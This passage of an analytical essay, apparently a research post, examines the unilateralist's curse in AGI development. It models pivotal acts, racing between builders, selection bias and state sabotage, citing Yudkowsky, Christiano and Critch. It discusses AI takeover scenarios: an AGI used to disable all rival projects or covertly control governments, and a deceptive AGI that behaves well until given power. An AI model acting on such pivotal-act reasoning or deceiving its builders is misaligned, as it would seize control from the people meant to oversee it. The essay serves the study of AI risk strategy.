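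So "build AGI" can have a positive V* for people alive now, while "deploy AGI this year instead of two years later" has a negative one. The curse applies more plausibly to the second decision. Each builder decides for itself when its system is ready, one premature launch could be enough for a catastrophe, and the builder with the most favourable view of its own safety work is likely to launch first. But the race and the saviour premium also push builders to deploy early, and outsiders can't tell which of these reasons led a builder to deploy too early.

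## Would a pivotal act counter the curse among AI builders?

Each new builder raises the chance that somebody launches AGI by mistake, so one remedy would be to stop new builders from appearing. Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* comes close to this argument but doesn't mention the unilateralist's curse. No well-known supporter of pivotal acts seems to have argued from the curse, so the version below is a reconstruction from Yudkowsky's premises.

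1. The number of actors who can build AGI grows. Weaker and weaker actors, with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to do it.
2. One builder is enough. If it runs an unsafe AGI at a dangerous level of ability, everybody dies and nobody can try again.
3. Persuasion will not stop all of them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety led some of the large laboratories, and he named Facebook AI Research.
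4. Building something weak and harmless doesn't stop the others.
5. Whoever has AGI while the number of such actors is "few or one" must therefore use it to take the option of building away from everyone else.

Yudkowsky adds that no weak, safe system could prevent every other AGI. If one could, he argues, people could probably already do it without AI. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. An AI strong enough to overcome those opponents is also strong enough to be dangerous, and he compares it to a nuclear core that melts down unless its operators maintain it. Critch opposes pivotal acts, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he quotes this point about weak acts and calls it correct.

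A pivotal act therefore involves launching a dangerous AGI, and the builder has to get it right the first time. The builder can't practise destroying the world's GPUs, because people would notice the first failure. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that could carry out the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, since he expects everyone to die otherwise. Most of *AGI Ruin* argues that nobody is on course to meet even that low standard with present methods. Yudkowsky is describing what he thinks survival would take, not advising any existing company to try it.

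### What a successful act would change

If launching AGI now is harmful, with V* = −1, the chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead is 16% with one capable builder, 40% with three, and 82% with ten. On Yudkowsky's timetable, five more actors become able to destroy the world about two years after the first, which brings the total to six and the chance to 65%. A successful pivotal act stops this growth. If it came when there were three capable builders, the chance would stay at 40% instead of rising to 82%. By the time there were ten, most of the danger would already exist, which is why he wants the act done early.

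These figures leave out the chance that the act itself goes wrong. They also depend on the builders' errors being independent. If all the builders made the same error, ten would be no more dangerous than one, and stopping their number from growing would not reduce the danger.

Yudkowsky's view of the builders doesn't fit the curse very well either, because he thinks nearly everyone who could build AGI, not just an outlier, is badly wrong about the danger. If each builder had a 90% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be 90% with one builder and 99% with two. Additional builders would add little risk, because the first would probably be fatal.

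More builders can also add to the danger when nobody misjudges anything. If each launch has an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, and every builder knows this and launches anyway, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14% after three launches and 40% after ten. That danger would come from taking a known risk too many times, not from the curse.

A successful pivotal act would help in all of these cases except the one where the builders share every error, because it stops builders whatever their reasons. This is an advantage over gentler remedies such as sharing estimates, which helps only against honest mistakes, and reducing enmity between teams, which helps only against a race. Supporters of the act therefore don't need the curse to argue for it, only the belief that somebody will launch an unsafe AGI, for whatever reason, unless someone else prevents it.

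### Does one act have to do it all?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees with much of the argument. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that there may be no clear warning that people agree on. He also thinks "don't build powerful AI" is a difficult policy, because it requires a kind of cooperation between countries that has often failed even when the stakes were plain and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

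Even so, he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. In his view, well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research and by convincingly demonstrating what an unaligned system might do. They could also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively, which presumably means easy opportunities such as unclaimed profits and badly defended computers. None of these contributions has to be pivotal on its own. He thinks the search for one decisive act has led people to unrealistic pictures of the future and of what AI companies should do. He says he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them, and he spends only a few sentences on this one.

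In the model's terms, Christiano disputes the premise that one reckless builder is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose safe AI systems protect the world well enough that it survives one unsafe launch, and a catastrophe takes two. With ten builders and V* = −1, the chance of catastrophe falls from 82% to 49%, or to 20% if it takes three. A modest defence could therefore remove much of the danger without anyone having to stop the other builders.

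Whether such a defence would exist in time depends on how suddenly AI improves. Christiano expects gradual progress. He thinks that before any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human research. Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump, after which one system can defeat everybody, and this would leave little time to build defences. But if progress is gradual, a single careful builder may never have enough of a lead to disarm the rest, because its rivals would have systems nearly as strong.

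Christiano also objects that a company able to stop everyone else from using powerful computers could impose any other policy it liked. He thinks states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence and would respond more strongly than Yudkowsky expects. He argues that preferring this route to ordinary political influence requires extreme confidence about how politics will go, and that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to know enough about government to justify it. Persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano thinks the chance of it is much higher than the overall chance of survival Yudkowsky gives humanity.

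A commenter on Critch's 2022 post against pivotal act intentions raised a similar problem. The commenter argued that if a company melted the world's GPUs, every government would regard it as an enemy. Unless the company could defend itself against their armies, they would destroy it and rebuild the chip factories, and the race would resume in a more hostile world. Another commenter answered that melting the existing GPUs would not count as a pivotal act, because the act must also prevent new ones. He suggested, only as an illustration, that long-lasting nanomachines that attacked GPUs and did little else might achieve this. The first commenter expected people to design chips that the machines would not recognise.

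If the number of capable builders drops for only a few years, the chance of a wrong launch given above starts to climb again afterward. An actor that wants to hold the number down has to keep enforcing its decision, which looks much more like governing the world than like a single act.

### Who should stop the other builders?

Critch accepts more of the reconstructed argument than Christiano does. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. In the second claim, though, he replaces "the group allows" with "the world allows". He argues that these claims don't imply that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware, because other people can stop those projects.

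Critch's alternative begins before anybody has AGI. A company working towards it will probably develop other surprising capabilities along the way. It can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and who can then help bring in regulation. Critch does think humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, and he suggests devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse. But he objects to AGI companies being the ones who plan to build and use them.

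The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that governments hadn't banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, even though they had plenty of ideas for regulating it and had seen frightening demonstrations. He thought AI would be harder to regulate, since everybody knows what a plague looks like and there is no huge commercial demand for more dangerous viruses. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, and promised to change how he spoke of pivotal acts if Critch's plan for emergency shutdown tools succeeded. Critch answered that, looking at the world from outside, he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but he still thought it unproductive to give up on existing institutions.

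Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Dangerous viruses threaten individual people, but an AI that could overthrow a government threatens the government, and states may act faster to protect themselves. About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his prediction because the world had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research, though there was still no ban and he didn't expect one.

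Later events partly support each of them. The July 2026 statement by AI company employees asked the US government for the kind of outside help Critch had in mind, but a request for the means to slow down falls far short of the enforced worldwide limits that would keep the number of builders from growing.

One commenter suggested that a company build a safe AGI, try to persuade governments to act, and keep a unilateral shutdown in reserve. Another thought this might reduce to the unilateral plan, since the company would decide when persuasion had failed. A company with an AGI could also persuade in many ways, from ordinary lobbying to covert control of governments. Beyond some point, a government's consent would no longer show that anyone except the company had made the decision.

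### Could the plan alone make rivals race?

Critch mainly objects that preparing for a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, so other institutions stop trusting it. As it grows, its staff trust each other less. If the company gets a powerful system, its employees will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them. Staff who leave will also reveal the plan, and rivals who fear for their property, or even their physical safety, will take more risks to win.

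Wentworth didn't deny these drawbacks, but he said the comparison that matters is between the chance of human extinction if people aim for a unilateral act and the chance if they aim for a joint one. In his view, a unilateral act is so much easier that aiming for it raises the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after counting the hostile reactions. Critch replied that Wentworth was treating the act as if it could happen without years of preparation. Neither gave figures. Another commenter doubted that the intention would change much, because the companies already had plenty of reasons to race. Critch had observed that the leading companies did not seem to hold such plans, so nobody had been able to check his prediction of how rivals would react.

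*Claim*, a forum post by a user called yefreitor, models the worry as a game in which two equally capable builders each choose whether to race or hold back. A launch ends in catastrophe with probability p, in which case both get −1. If it succeeds, the builder that launched the first safe AGI gets u₁ and the other gets a smaller payoff, u₂. If neither races, both get zero.

With a credible plan for a pivotal act, there is only one launch, because the winner immediately takes control of all other AI development. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The payoffs to a builder are:

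Both race: (1 − p)(u₁ + u₂)/2 − p

Race alone: (1 − p)u₁ − p

Hold back while the other races: (1 − p)u₂ − p

Without a pivotal act, both AGIs get launched if both builders race, and the world has to survive two independent risks. The payoff when both race is then

(1 − p)²(u₁ + u₂)/2 − (1 − (1 − p)²)

while the other payoffs stay the same.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only its own. With a pivotal act, both builders racing is always an equilibrium. If the rival is going to race, there will be one launch anyway, so holding back doesn't make the world any safer and gives the rival the win. Without a pivotal act, holding back does remove a risk, and both racing is an equilibrium only if

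p < (u₁ − u₂) / (u₁ + u₂ + 2)

In either case, neither racing is an equilibrium if p is greater than u₁/(1 + u₁). These conditions, which yefreitor derived with software and did not check carefully, are correct. For u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.5, the limits are 14% and 50%, and the game gives these outcomes:

| Chance of catastrophe per launch | With a pivotal act | Without a pivotal act |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both race; total risk 10% | Both race; total risk 19% |
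| 30% | Both race; total risk 30% | One races; total risk 30% |
| 60% | Both race (60%) or neither does (0%) | Neither races; total risk 0% |

yefreitor calls the situation without a pivotal act "potentially a much safer situation". With these payoffs, that is true only when each launch is more likely than not to end in catastrophe. At 10%, the pivotal act cuts the total risk almost in half, because the builders would race in any case and only one of them gets to launch. At 30%, it makes no difference as long as the builders know which of them will hold back. If they don't, the game also has an equilibrium in which each races about two times in three, and the total risk without a pivotal act is then about 36%.

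The plan does the most harm where the danger is greatest, which is awkward for its supporters because they usually think an ordinary launch would be disastrous. But the builders act on their own estimates. If they believed Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% risk of catastrophe and valued winning as much as avoiding one, they would not both hold back, with or without the plan. If they valued winning only a fifth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium once the risk reached about 17%, so a pivotal act could undo restraint even at risks the builders themselves admit.

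In the game with a pivotal act, mutual restraint is always a trembling-hand equilibrium when p is above u₁/(1 + u₁). This means that it still holds if each player allows for a small chance that the other will slip and do the opposite. A builder that races alone is then strictly worse off than if it had held back, and a tiny chance that the rival races can't change that. yefreitor wrongly concludes that mutual restraint is never such an equilibrium, because he requires holding back to be at least as good as racing whatever the rival does, which is a stricter condition than the concept imposes.

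The correction matters because it shows how much a builder can distrust its rival and still do better by holding back. At p = 60%, with a pivotal act and the same payoffs, a builder should hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival will race is more than two in three. If the rival's plan frightens it, because losing would mean hacked computers and confiscated hardware, u₂ falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and it should race once it thinks that chance is above 40%. This illustrates Critch's point that a threatening plan makes a rival less patient even when the danger and the prize are the same as before.

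The game assumes that the pivotal act always works and that racing never makes a launch more dangerous. Dropping either assumption could change the result. If builders who race also cut their safety work, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a single launch would be riskier and having only one would help less.

### Who defends pivotal acts now?

MIRI, the institute that did the most to spread the idea of a pivotal act, now asks governments to stop all AI builders. Its statement *The Problem* calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not intervene to halt development. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's post about the institute's 2024 strategy, says MIRI aims to stop AGI research entirely and knows this probably won't work. According to the encyclopedia article *Nate Soares*, the 2025 book by Soares and Yudkowsky argues that international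 regulation will probably be needed to keep developers from racing to build catastrophically dangerous systems. In May 2026, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed an international agreement on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

The change is smaller than it looks, because even in 2022 Yudkowsky allowed an exception to his claim that joint restraint would only buy time: "unless computer hardware and computer software progress are both brought to complete severe halts". An international halt is an attempt at that exception. It rests on the same premises, that the number of builders grows and that one is enough, but governments would remove the option instead of the first company with AGI. Governments already have police and armies, which also answers the objection that only an AGI could do the job.

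Others think such a halt could not last. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean being left behind permanently, so the incentive to break out of an agreement would be too strong.

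People who share that doubt still have reason to consider a pivotal act, and the case for one has become gloomier. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* supposes that researchers learn to build AGI that follows human orders. Unless someone then prevents it, AGI spreads to many owners, whose systems may soon be able to improve themselves. The post compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, which is played only once and which the first to attack probably wins. But if AI improves fairly slowly, the act needed to prevent this spread would be "risky or bloody". The post presents the outcome as frighteningly likely but acknowledges good arguments that it isn't inevitable. It can't count as an endorsement of a pivotal act, because on this account both acting and not acting may end in disaster.

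Few people openly recommend that a company prepare a pivotal act, but this is weak evidence about what people believe, since Yudkowsky expected such acts to remain outside acceptable discussion.

A more modest defence came from a commenter on Critch's post, who agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act might be a bad idea. He suggested a norm that well-meaning people who find themselves with an AI able to stop every other project should use it to do so. He didn't think the norm would speed up a race, because bad actors would seize power with or without it, and good ones should be equally happy for another good team to get there first. He accepted that a team might act before its AI was safe, but thought it could weigh that risk against the risk of waiting for someone else's unsafe AI. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in this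 calculation. The selection effect is one such reason, because if several honest teams make the calculation, the first to act is likely to be one that has overestimated how safe its AI is.

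## Is the actor who attempts a pivotal act the one most likely to be wrong?

Critics of pivotal acts can use the selection effect to argue that such acts are a poor remedy for overconfident builders. If the builder that attempts a pivotal act is probably the one that most overrates it, an overconfident builder would be carrying out the remedy.

No well-known critic seems to have set out this argument in full, so it is a reconstruction, like the case for the act. Tan comes closest, but he applies the curse to builders that hurry to reach AGI first, not to what the winner might then do to the others. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch attacks the argument that the first builder of AGI should stop all the others if it believes it can safely give its AGI instructions. A builder may believe this mistakenly, but Critch objects on other grounds and doesn't mention the curse.

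### Failure risk and baseline risk

The baseline risk, q, is the chance of catastrophe if nobody attempts a pivotal act. The failure risk, f, is the chance that the attempt itself leads to a catastrophe. If both catastrophes would be equally bad, an attempt is worthwhile only if f is lower than q, and its true value is

V* = q − f

With q at 40% and f at 30%, for example, the act would lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points.

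This is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes that a successful act removes all the danger. Suppose instead that a risk r remains afterwards. The total chance of catastrophe is then f + (1 − f)r, and the act is worthwhile only if

f < (q − r) / (1 − r)

If q is 50% and r is 20%, f has to be below 37.5%. If q is 25% and r is 10%, f has to be below about 17%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to expect r to be well above zero. It distinguishes five catastrophic risks from AI and argues that solving alignment would by itself remove only one of them. People might also prevent the misuse of AGI for years and then fail when the technology or the people in charge change. After a pivotal act, the people in charge would include whoever carried it out.

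Defenders of pivotal acts mostly talk about q. One of them, commenting on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, wrote that a "safer" choice can mean one less likely to cause a bad outcome or one less likely to be followed by a bad outcome. The commenter's example was the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the risk of harm from the tests, but the commenter thought the absence of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a builder that refuses to attempt a pivotal act can't cause a catastrophe by attempting one, but everybody still faces q.

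Another commenter in the same discussion thought the size of q was one of the main points of disagreement. People who think doom is very likely may favour risky acts, while people who are "a few bits more optimistic" may not. Each bit halves the odds of catastrophe. Suppose an act has a 60% risk of failure. If the odds of catastrophe without it are 32 to 1, q is 97% and the act looks well worth trying. For someone three bits more optimistic, the odds are 4 to 1, so q is 80% and the act still looks worthwhile. For someone five bits more optimistic, the odds are even, so q is 50% and the act is worse than doing nothing.

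The defender replied that a pivotal act is more like a specific key for a specific lock than a desperate gamble, because a good outcome requires many particular things to go right. But this still amounts to claiming that q is very high unless somebody finds the key, and that f is much lower for a few well-chosen acts than for most.

Yudkowsky's standard in *AGI Ruin*, less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, only makes sense if q, the chance of catastrophe without the act, is very high. If catastrophe is otherwise almost certain, an act that leaves a 50% chance of it (f) cuts the risk in half, and the act would be a mistake only if the builder had badly misjudged it. If q is between 10% and 25%, the range Amodei gave in 2023, the same act makes catastrophe two to five times as likely.

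### The size of the overestimate

Critics who rely on the curse argue instead that the builder that acts has probably overestimated q − f. Suppose N builders are equally good at judging an act, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The table shows how far the highest estimate exceeds the truth on average. The last column assumes a typical error (one standard deviation) of ten percentage points.

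| Number of builders | Expected overestimate, in standard deviations | Expected overestimate if the typical error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 18.7 points |

With two builders, the gap between their independent estimates averages 1.13 standard deviations, so the higher estimate is an average of about 0.56 standard deviations above their midpoint. Each additional builder adds less to the selection effect, so going from one builder to five matters much more than going from ten to fifteen.

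An overestimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Suppose five builders each estimate the gain from acting, with a typical error of ten points. If q is 40% and f is 30%, the true gain is ten points, and the most confident builder on average estimates it at about 22 but is still right to act. If q is 25% and f is 30%, the act would do harm, but the most confident builder on average expects a gain of about seven points, and there is an 84% chance that at least one of the five thinks the act worthwhile. The selection effect is the same size in both cases. Proponents can therefore be right that q is high even if critics are right that whoever acts has overestimated the benefit.

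The two points affect each other, because a builder can overestimate the gain by putting q too high, f too low, or both. If builders are equally unsure about q and f, the selection effect divides equally between them. But informed people disagree far more about the danger from AI in general than engineers usually disagree about a particular plan. If the typical error is 20 points for q and 10 points for f, the highest of five estimates of the gain is about 26 points too high, and 21 of those points come from q. The builder that acts would then be selected more for its fear of other builders than for its confidence in itself. A large q makes the act more worthwhile if it is real, but q is also the number that builders are most likely to get wrong.

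Bostrom and colleagues describe a case with both mistakes. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb. By then he believed he had overestimated the German threat (q) and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively (f). Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision was a mistake.

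### Most confident, so most likely wrong?

Critics argue, in short, that the most confident builder is the most likely to be wrong. This is true in one sense if the act has the same value whoever attempts it, as Bostrom and colleagues assume. The builders' estimates then differ only because their errors differ, so the builder with the highest estimate must have overestimated the value the most, or underestimated it the least.

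If errors are symmetrical, the builders with the highest and lowest estimates of a pivotal act's value err by the same amount on average, in opposite directions, and each is equally likely to have made the largest error in the group. If the act is good, the builder with the highest estimate is the least likely to make the wrong decision, because the others are more likely to hold back when they should act. So the warning that the actor who attempts a pivotal act is the one most likely to be wrong is sound only for harmful acts.

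### When confidence is partly deserved

Some builders would probably be better than others at carrying out a pivotal act. One may understand its AGI better, have better security or make fewer mistakes under pressure. Its risk of failure would then be lower, so its confidence may be justified.

Suppose each builder has its own true value. Let τ be the standard deviation of these true values and σ the standard deviation of the errors in estimating them. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the highest of five is on average 1.16√(τ² + σ²) above the group's mean. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that average lead reflects a higher true value, and the rest is error. The table gives the results for five builders in units of σ.

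| Spread of real differences (τ) | Real advantage of the most confident builder | Its overestimate of itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 0.52 |

When the two spreads are equal, the most confident builder is on average 0.82 better than the mean but overrates itself by the same amount, so it is about half as good, relative to the mean, as it thinks it is. It is still probably a better choice than a builder picked at random. With only two builders, the more confident one is the better of the two 75% of the time.

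Competence affects f more than q. The danger from everyone else's AI, q, is much the same whichever builder is judging it, so disagreement about q is mostly error. Suppose that real differences in f, errors about f and errors about q each have a spread of ten points. The most confident of five builders then expects a gain 20 points above the average builder's true gain. Only about seven of those points come from being more competent, and the other 13 or so are overestimation.

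This calculation may also overrate confident builders, because it assumes that a better builder tends to rate itself more highly. A team that tests its AGI thoroughly is likely to find more ways for it to fail, while a careless team finds few and feels safe. If this happens often enough, the most confident builder could be worse than average. Outsiders would then have to judge a builder's competence by something else, such as its record of predicting its own failures.

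### Errors that everyone shares

The builders' errors are unlikely to be independent. If the correlation between any two builders' errors is ρ, each error can be split into a part that all the builders share and a part specific to that builder. Only the specific part can make one builder more confident than the others, so the selection effect is √(1 − ρ) times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. The shared part is the same whichever builder acts.

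| Correlation (ρ) | Overestimate from selection, five builders | Typical size of the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.95 |

The errors in both columns are measured in standard deviations of a single builder's total error. The shared error is as likely to make everyone too cautious as too bold, so it doesn't push the group towards action on average. If the builders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of five builders attempts a harmful act with V* = −1, compared with 58% if their errors are independent and 16% for a single builder.

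Highly correlated errors therefore weaken the critics' argument from selection. When builders agree about everything, the most confident one is hardly more mistaken than the others, though they may all be badly mistaken.

The five risks in *Against racing to AGI* show how builders might all make the same error. Suppose that each risk has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe after a pivotal act. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 23%, but builders who think only about alignment would put it at 5%. They would all underestimate it by 18 points, and comparing their estimates would not expose the error. If they left the same risks out of q, the two omissions would partly cancel. But a builder is more likely to overlook these risks in its own plan than in a world full of rivals, because people tend to imagine what others might do with AGI more readily than what they might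 do with it themselves.

### What if only one builder could act?

A defender of pivotal acts can answer that there may be no group to select from. Yudkowsky wants the act to happen while only one actor, or very few, have AGI. With one actor (N = 1), the expected overestimate is zero. A lone builder can still be wrong, but no more often than anyone else making a hard decision alone.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a rule under which everyone capable of taking a step votes on whether to take it. Some people lack the ability only because they thought the step was a bad idea and stopped developing it, so the vote is skewed towards those who favoured the step from the beginning. The count of builders has the same problem. A group that thought AGI too dangerous never built one, so it isn't counted in N, although its opinion is part of the reason only one builder remains.

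Suppose that building AGI would be neither good nor bad overall, and that many groups consider it. About half underrate it and never start. Those that do start overrate it by 0.80 standard deviations on average, and a typical starter still overrates it by that much if all the others later go bankrupt. So a sole surviving builder's estimate can be biased by selection that happened when there were many possible builders.

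How much of that error carries over to the pivotal act depends on how similar the two judgements are. A group that underestimates how hard it is to control an AGI is more likely to start building one, and is likely to underestimate f later for the same reason. Other errors may not carry over. A builder could have started because it expected large profits, which tells us little about its opinion of pivotal acts. But some builders start because they fear what their rivals will do, and they would also estimate q to be high.

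The number of possible actors also grows with time. If the first builder decides against a pivotal act, the second faces the same decision once it can attempt one, and then the third. The chance that somebody attempts a harmful act therefore rises with each new builder, as does the chance of a wrong launch, even if the builders never all have the choice at the same time. Restraint by the leading builder postpones the act until a later builder is optimistic enough to attempt it.

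The number of actors is easy to miscount in advance. Until the late 1970s, people thought that only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. The staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism themselves and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Anyone who had counted only the governments would have put the number of actors at four and missed the magazine.

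Even a lone builder can be subject to a selection effect if it chooses among several plans. If it considers ten equally good plans and picks the one that looks best, it will overestimate that plan by 1.54 standard deviations on average, just as if ten builders had each judged one plan. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a commenter defending pivotal acts wanted people to look for ones that are less destructive than melting the world's GPUs and easier to align. One example was to use AGI to make fast-running copies of the best human thinkers, who could then watch AGI projects around the world and intervene before anything dangerous happened. Searching for better plans makes sense because some plans really are better than others, but a builder that finds an attractive plan after a long search should expect it to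 be less good than it looks.

### An act that needs AGI first

A builder has to launch an AGI before it can use one for a pivotal act, so the failure risk of the whole plan has two parts. Let a be the chance that building and running the AGI ends in catastrophe, and b the chance that the act goes wrong even though the AGI does what its builder wants, for example by starting a war. Then

f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

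If a is 20% and b is 10%, f is 28%, so with q at 25% the plan is a bad one. Suppose the builder goes ahead anyway and its AGI appears to work. The builder may now say that the danger of building is in the past, and compare only the remaining 10% with a q of 25%. The act then looks clearly worthwhile, although the plan was not at the beginning.

Whether the builder is right at this stage depends on when a misaligned AGI would do its damage. If it would have caused a catastrophe as soon as it ran, the builder has survived that danger and is right to ignore it. But Critch warns that an AGI could be deceptive, or misaligned in ways that people don't understand, and that using it for such a large intervention adds to the uncertainty. A deceptive AGI would behave well until its builder gave it the power to act on the world. In that case the 20% risk remains, f is still 28%, and a builder that counts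 only the 10% underestimates f just as it is about to give the AGI that power.

A builder should also ask what q would be if it had never started, because its own AGI could cause a catastrophe and its progress may push its rivals to hurry. If not starting would lower q from 25% to 20%, the builder should compare 28% with 20% when deciding whether to start. This matters less for a builder that would develop AGI in any case, for profit or to keep up with its competitors. But someone who founds a company to carry out a pivotal act can't take the company's existence as given.

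The need for AGI makes the curse more serious because it adds an earlier decision, whether to build AGI, that many more groups can make. A group builds AGI if it judges AGI safe enough to build, and attempts a pivotal act if it also judges AGI safe enough to use for one. Believing that its own AI is under control makes a group more likely to reach both judgments, so both decisions select for actors with that belief.

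### Sabotage by states

A state doesn't need AGI to interfere with another's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they want to make it stable enough that fear of sabotage discourages such a bid.

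Sabotage is usually less than a pivotal act, because a determined state can rebuild. The cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme widely attributed to the United States and Israel destroyed many centrifuges but only delayed the programme. The comparison between q and f still applies, where q is the danger from leaving the rival's project alone and f is mainly the danger of escalation into war. Sabotage doesn't require AGI, so f no longer includes the risk of losing control of one's own AI. But N is probably larger than for a pivotal act, because more states can damage an AI project than can build an AGI. The state that attacks is likely to be the one that most overestimates the danger from the project or most underestimates the risk of war.

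For a builder with a safe and useful project, this is the spoiler case. Without sabotage, the most optimistic builder decides whether somebody builds AGI, but if every capable state is ready to use sabotage, the most alarmed state decides whether anybody can. Anyone who thinks building AGI now would be very harmful may prefer the second arrangement, since it errs toward stopping projects. Those who, like Barnett, think AGI is worth building would see it as another way to block something good.

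A threat of sabotage that works never has to be carried out, but it can work only if the builder knows what would provoke it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubts that AI offers lines as clear as those that made nuclear deterrence possible. States can look at the same AI project and disagree about how close it is to a decisive advantage, whereas a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. With several rivals watching, a builder has to stay below the limit of the most nervous one, and it may not know which one that is.

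States' past judgments of each other's weapons programmes suggest what errors to expect. American officials overestimated how close Nazi Germany was to an atomic bomb, and then the Soviet Union tested one sooner than they expected. In the late 1950s they believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. The model assumes mistakes in both directions, but a state that underestimates its rival does nothing, while one that overestimates it may attack. However, the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while the Soviets were developing atomic and hydrogen bombs, although it feared both. When the risk of war is obvious, f is high for everybody, and even a state that exaggerates q may hold back.

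States fit the model worse than well-meaning builders do in other respects. They give their own survival and power more weight than the common good, so a state about to lose a race might sabotage the winner even if all its estimates were correct. The value of sabotage also depends on who carries it out, since attacks by a nuclear power and by a small neighbour carry different risks of escalation. Allies also share intelligence, so their errors are correlated.

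## How confident should an actor be before acting alone?

A careful bidder avoids the winner's curse by estimating what the oil would probably be worth if the bidder won, and lowering its bid to match, which economists call bid shading. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) finds similar reasoning in a computational model of takeover auctions. When one bidder bids well above the minimum, its rival drops out, because the rival would win mainly when its own information was misleadingly good.

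Bostrom and colleagues apply bid shading to an actor who could take a step alone. The actor works out what the step would be worth if its own estimate were the highest and everyone else had decided against acting, and goes ahead only if the step still looks good. It doesn't have to talk to anyone, but it usually needs a rough idea of how many others could act.

An actor can plan as if everyone else disagrees and nobody else will act, because its choice matters only in that case. If somebody else would take the step anyway, it happens whatever this actor does.

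*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post that applies a 1998 result about voting to the curse, works through the scientists who must decide whether to publish. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of n scientists forms an impression that is right with probability p. Suppose that everybody publishes whenever their own impression is favourable. A decisive scientist with a favourable impression then knows that the other n − 1 impressions were all unfavourable, so the chance that publication is good is

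1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

Suppose five scientists are each independently right 75% of the time about whether publishing a result would be good, and each publishes if their own impression is favourable. One scientist's choice then matters only if the other four have unfavourable impressions. If publishing was equally likely to be good or bad at the outset, one favourable impression against four unfavourable ones leaves a one in 28 chance that it is good. The scientist should therefore stay silent, so the rule of acting on one's own impression fails when everyone follows it.

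But if everyone reasons like this and always stays silent, their silence is no evidence of their impressions, and a scientist with a favourable one should publish after all. Each scientist with a favourable impression should therefore publish only some of the time, about 15% if there are 15 scientists. They then publish a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all trust their own impressions, but they also fail to publish a good paper about 18% of the time. As the number of scientists grows, the chance of publishing a harmful paper approaches about 42%.

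### The optimal threshold

Scientists with only a yes-or-no impression have to randomise. An actor with a numerical estimate can instead set a decision threshold, T, and act only if its estimate is higher. Bostrom and colleagues give the formula for the best threshold in their 2013 working paper:

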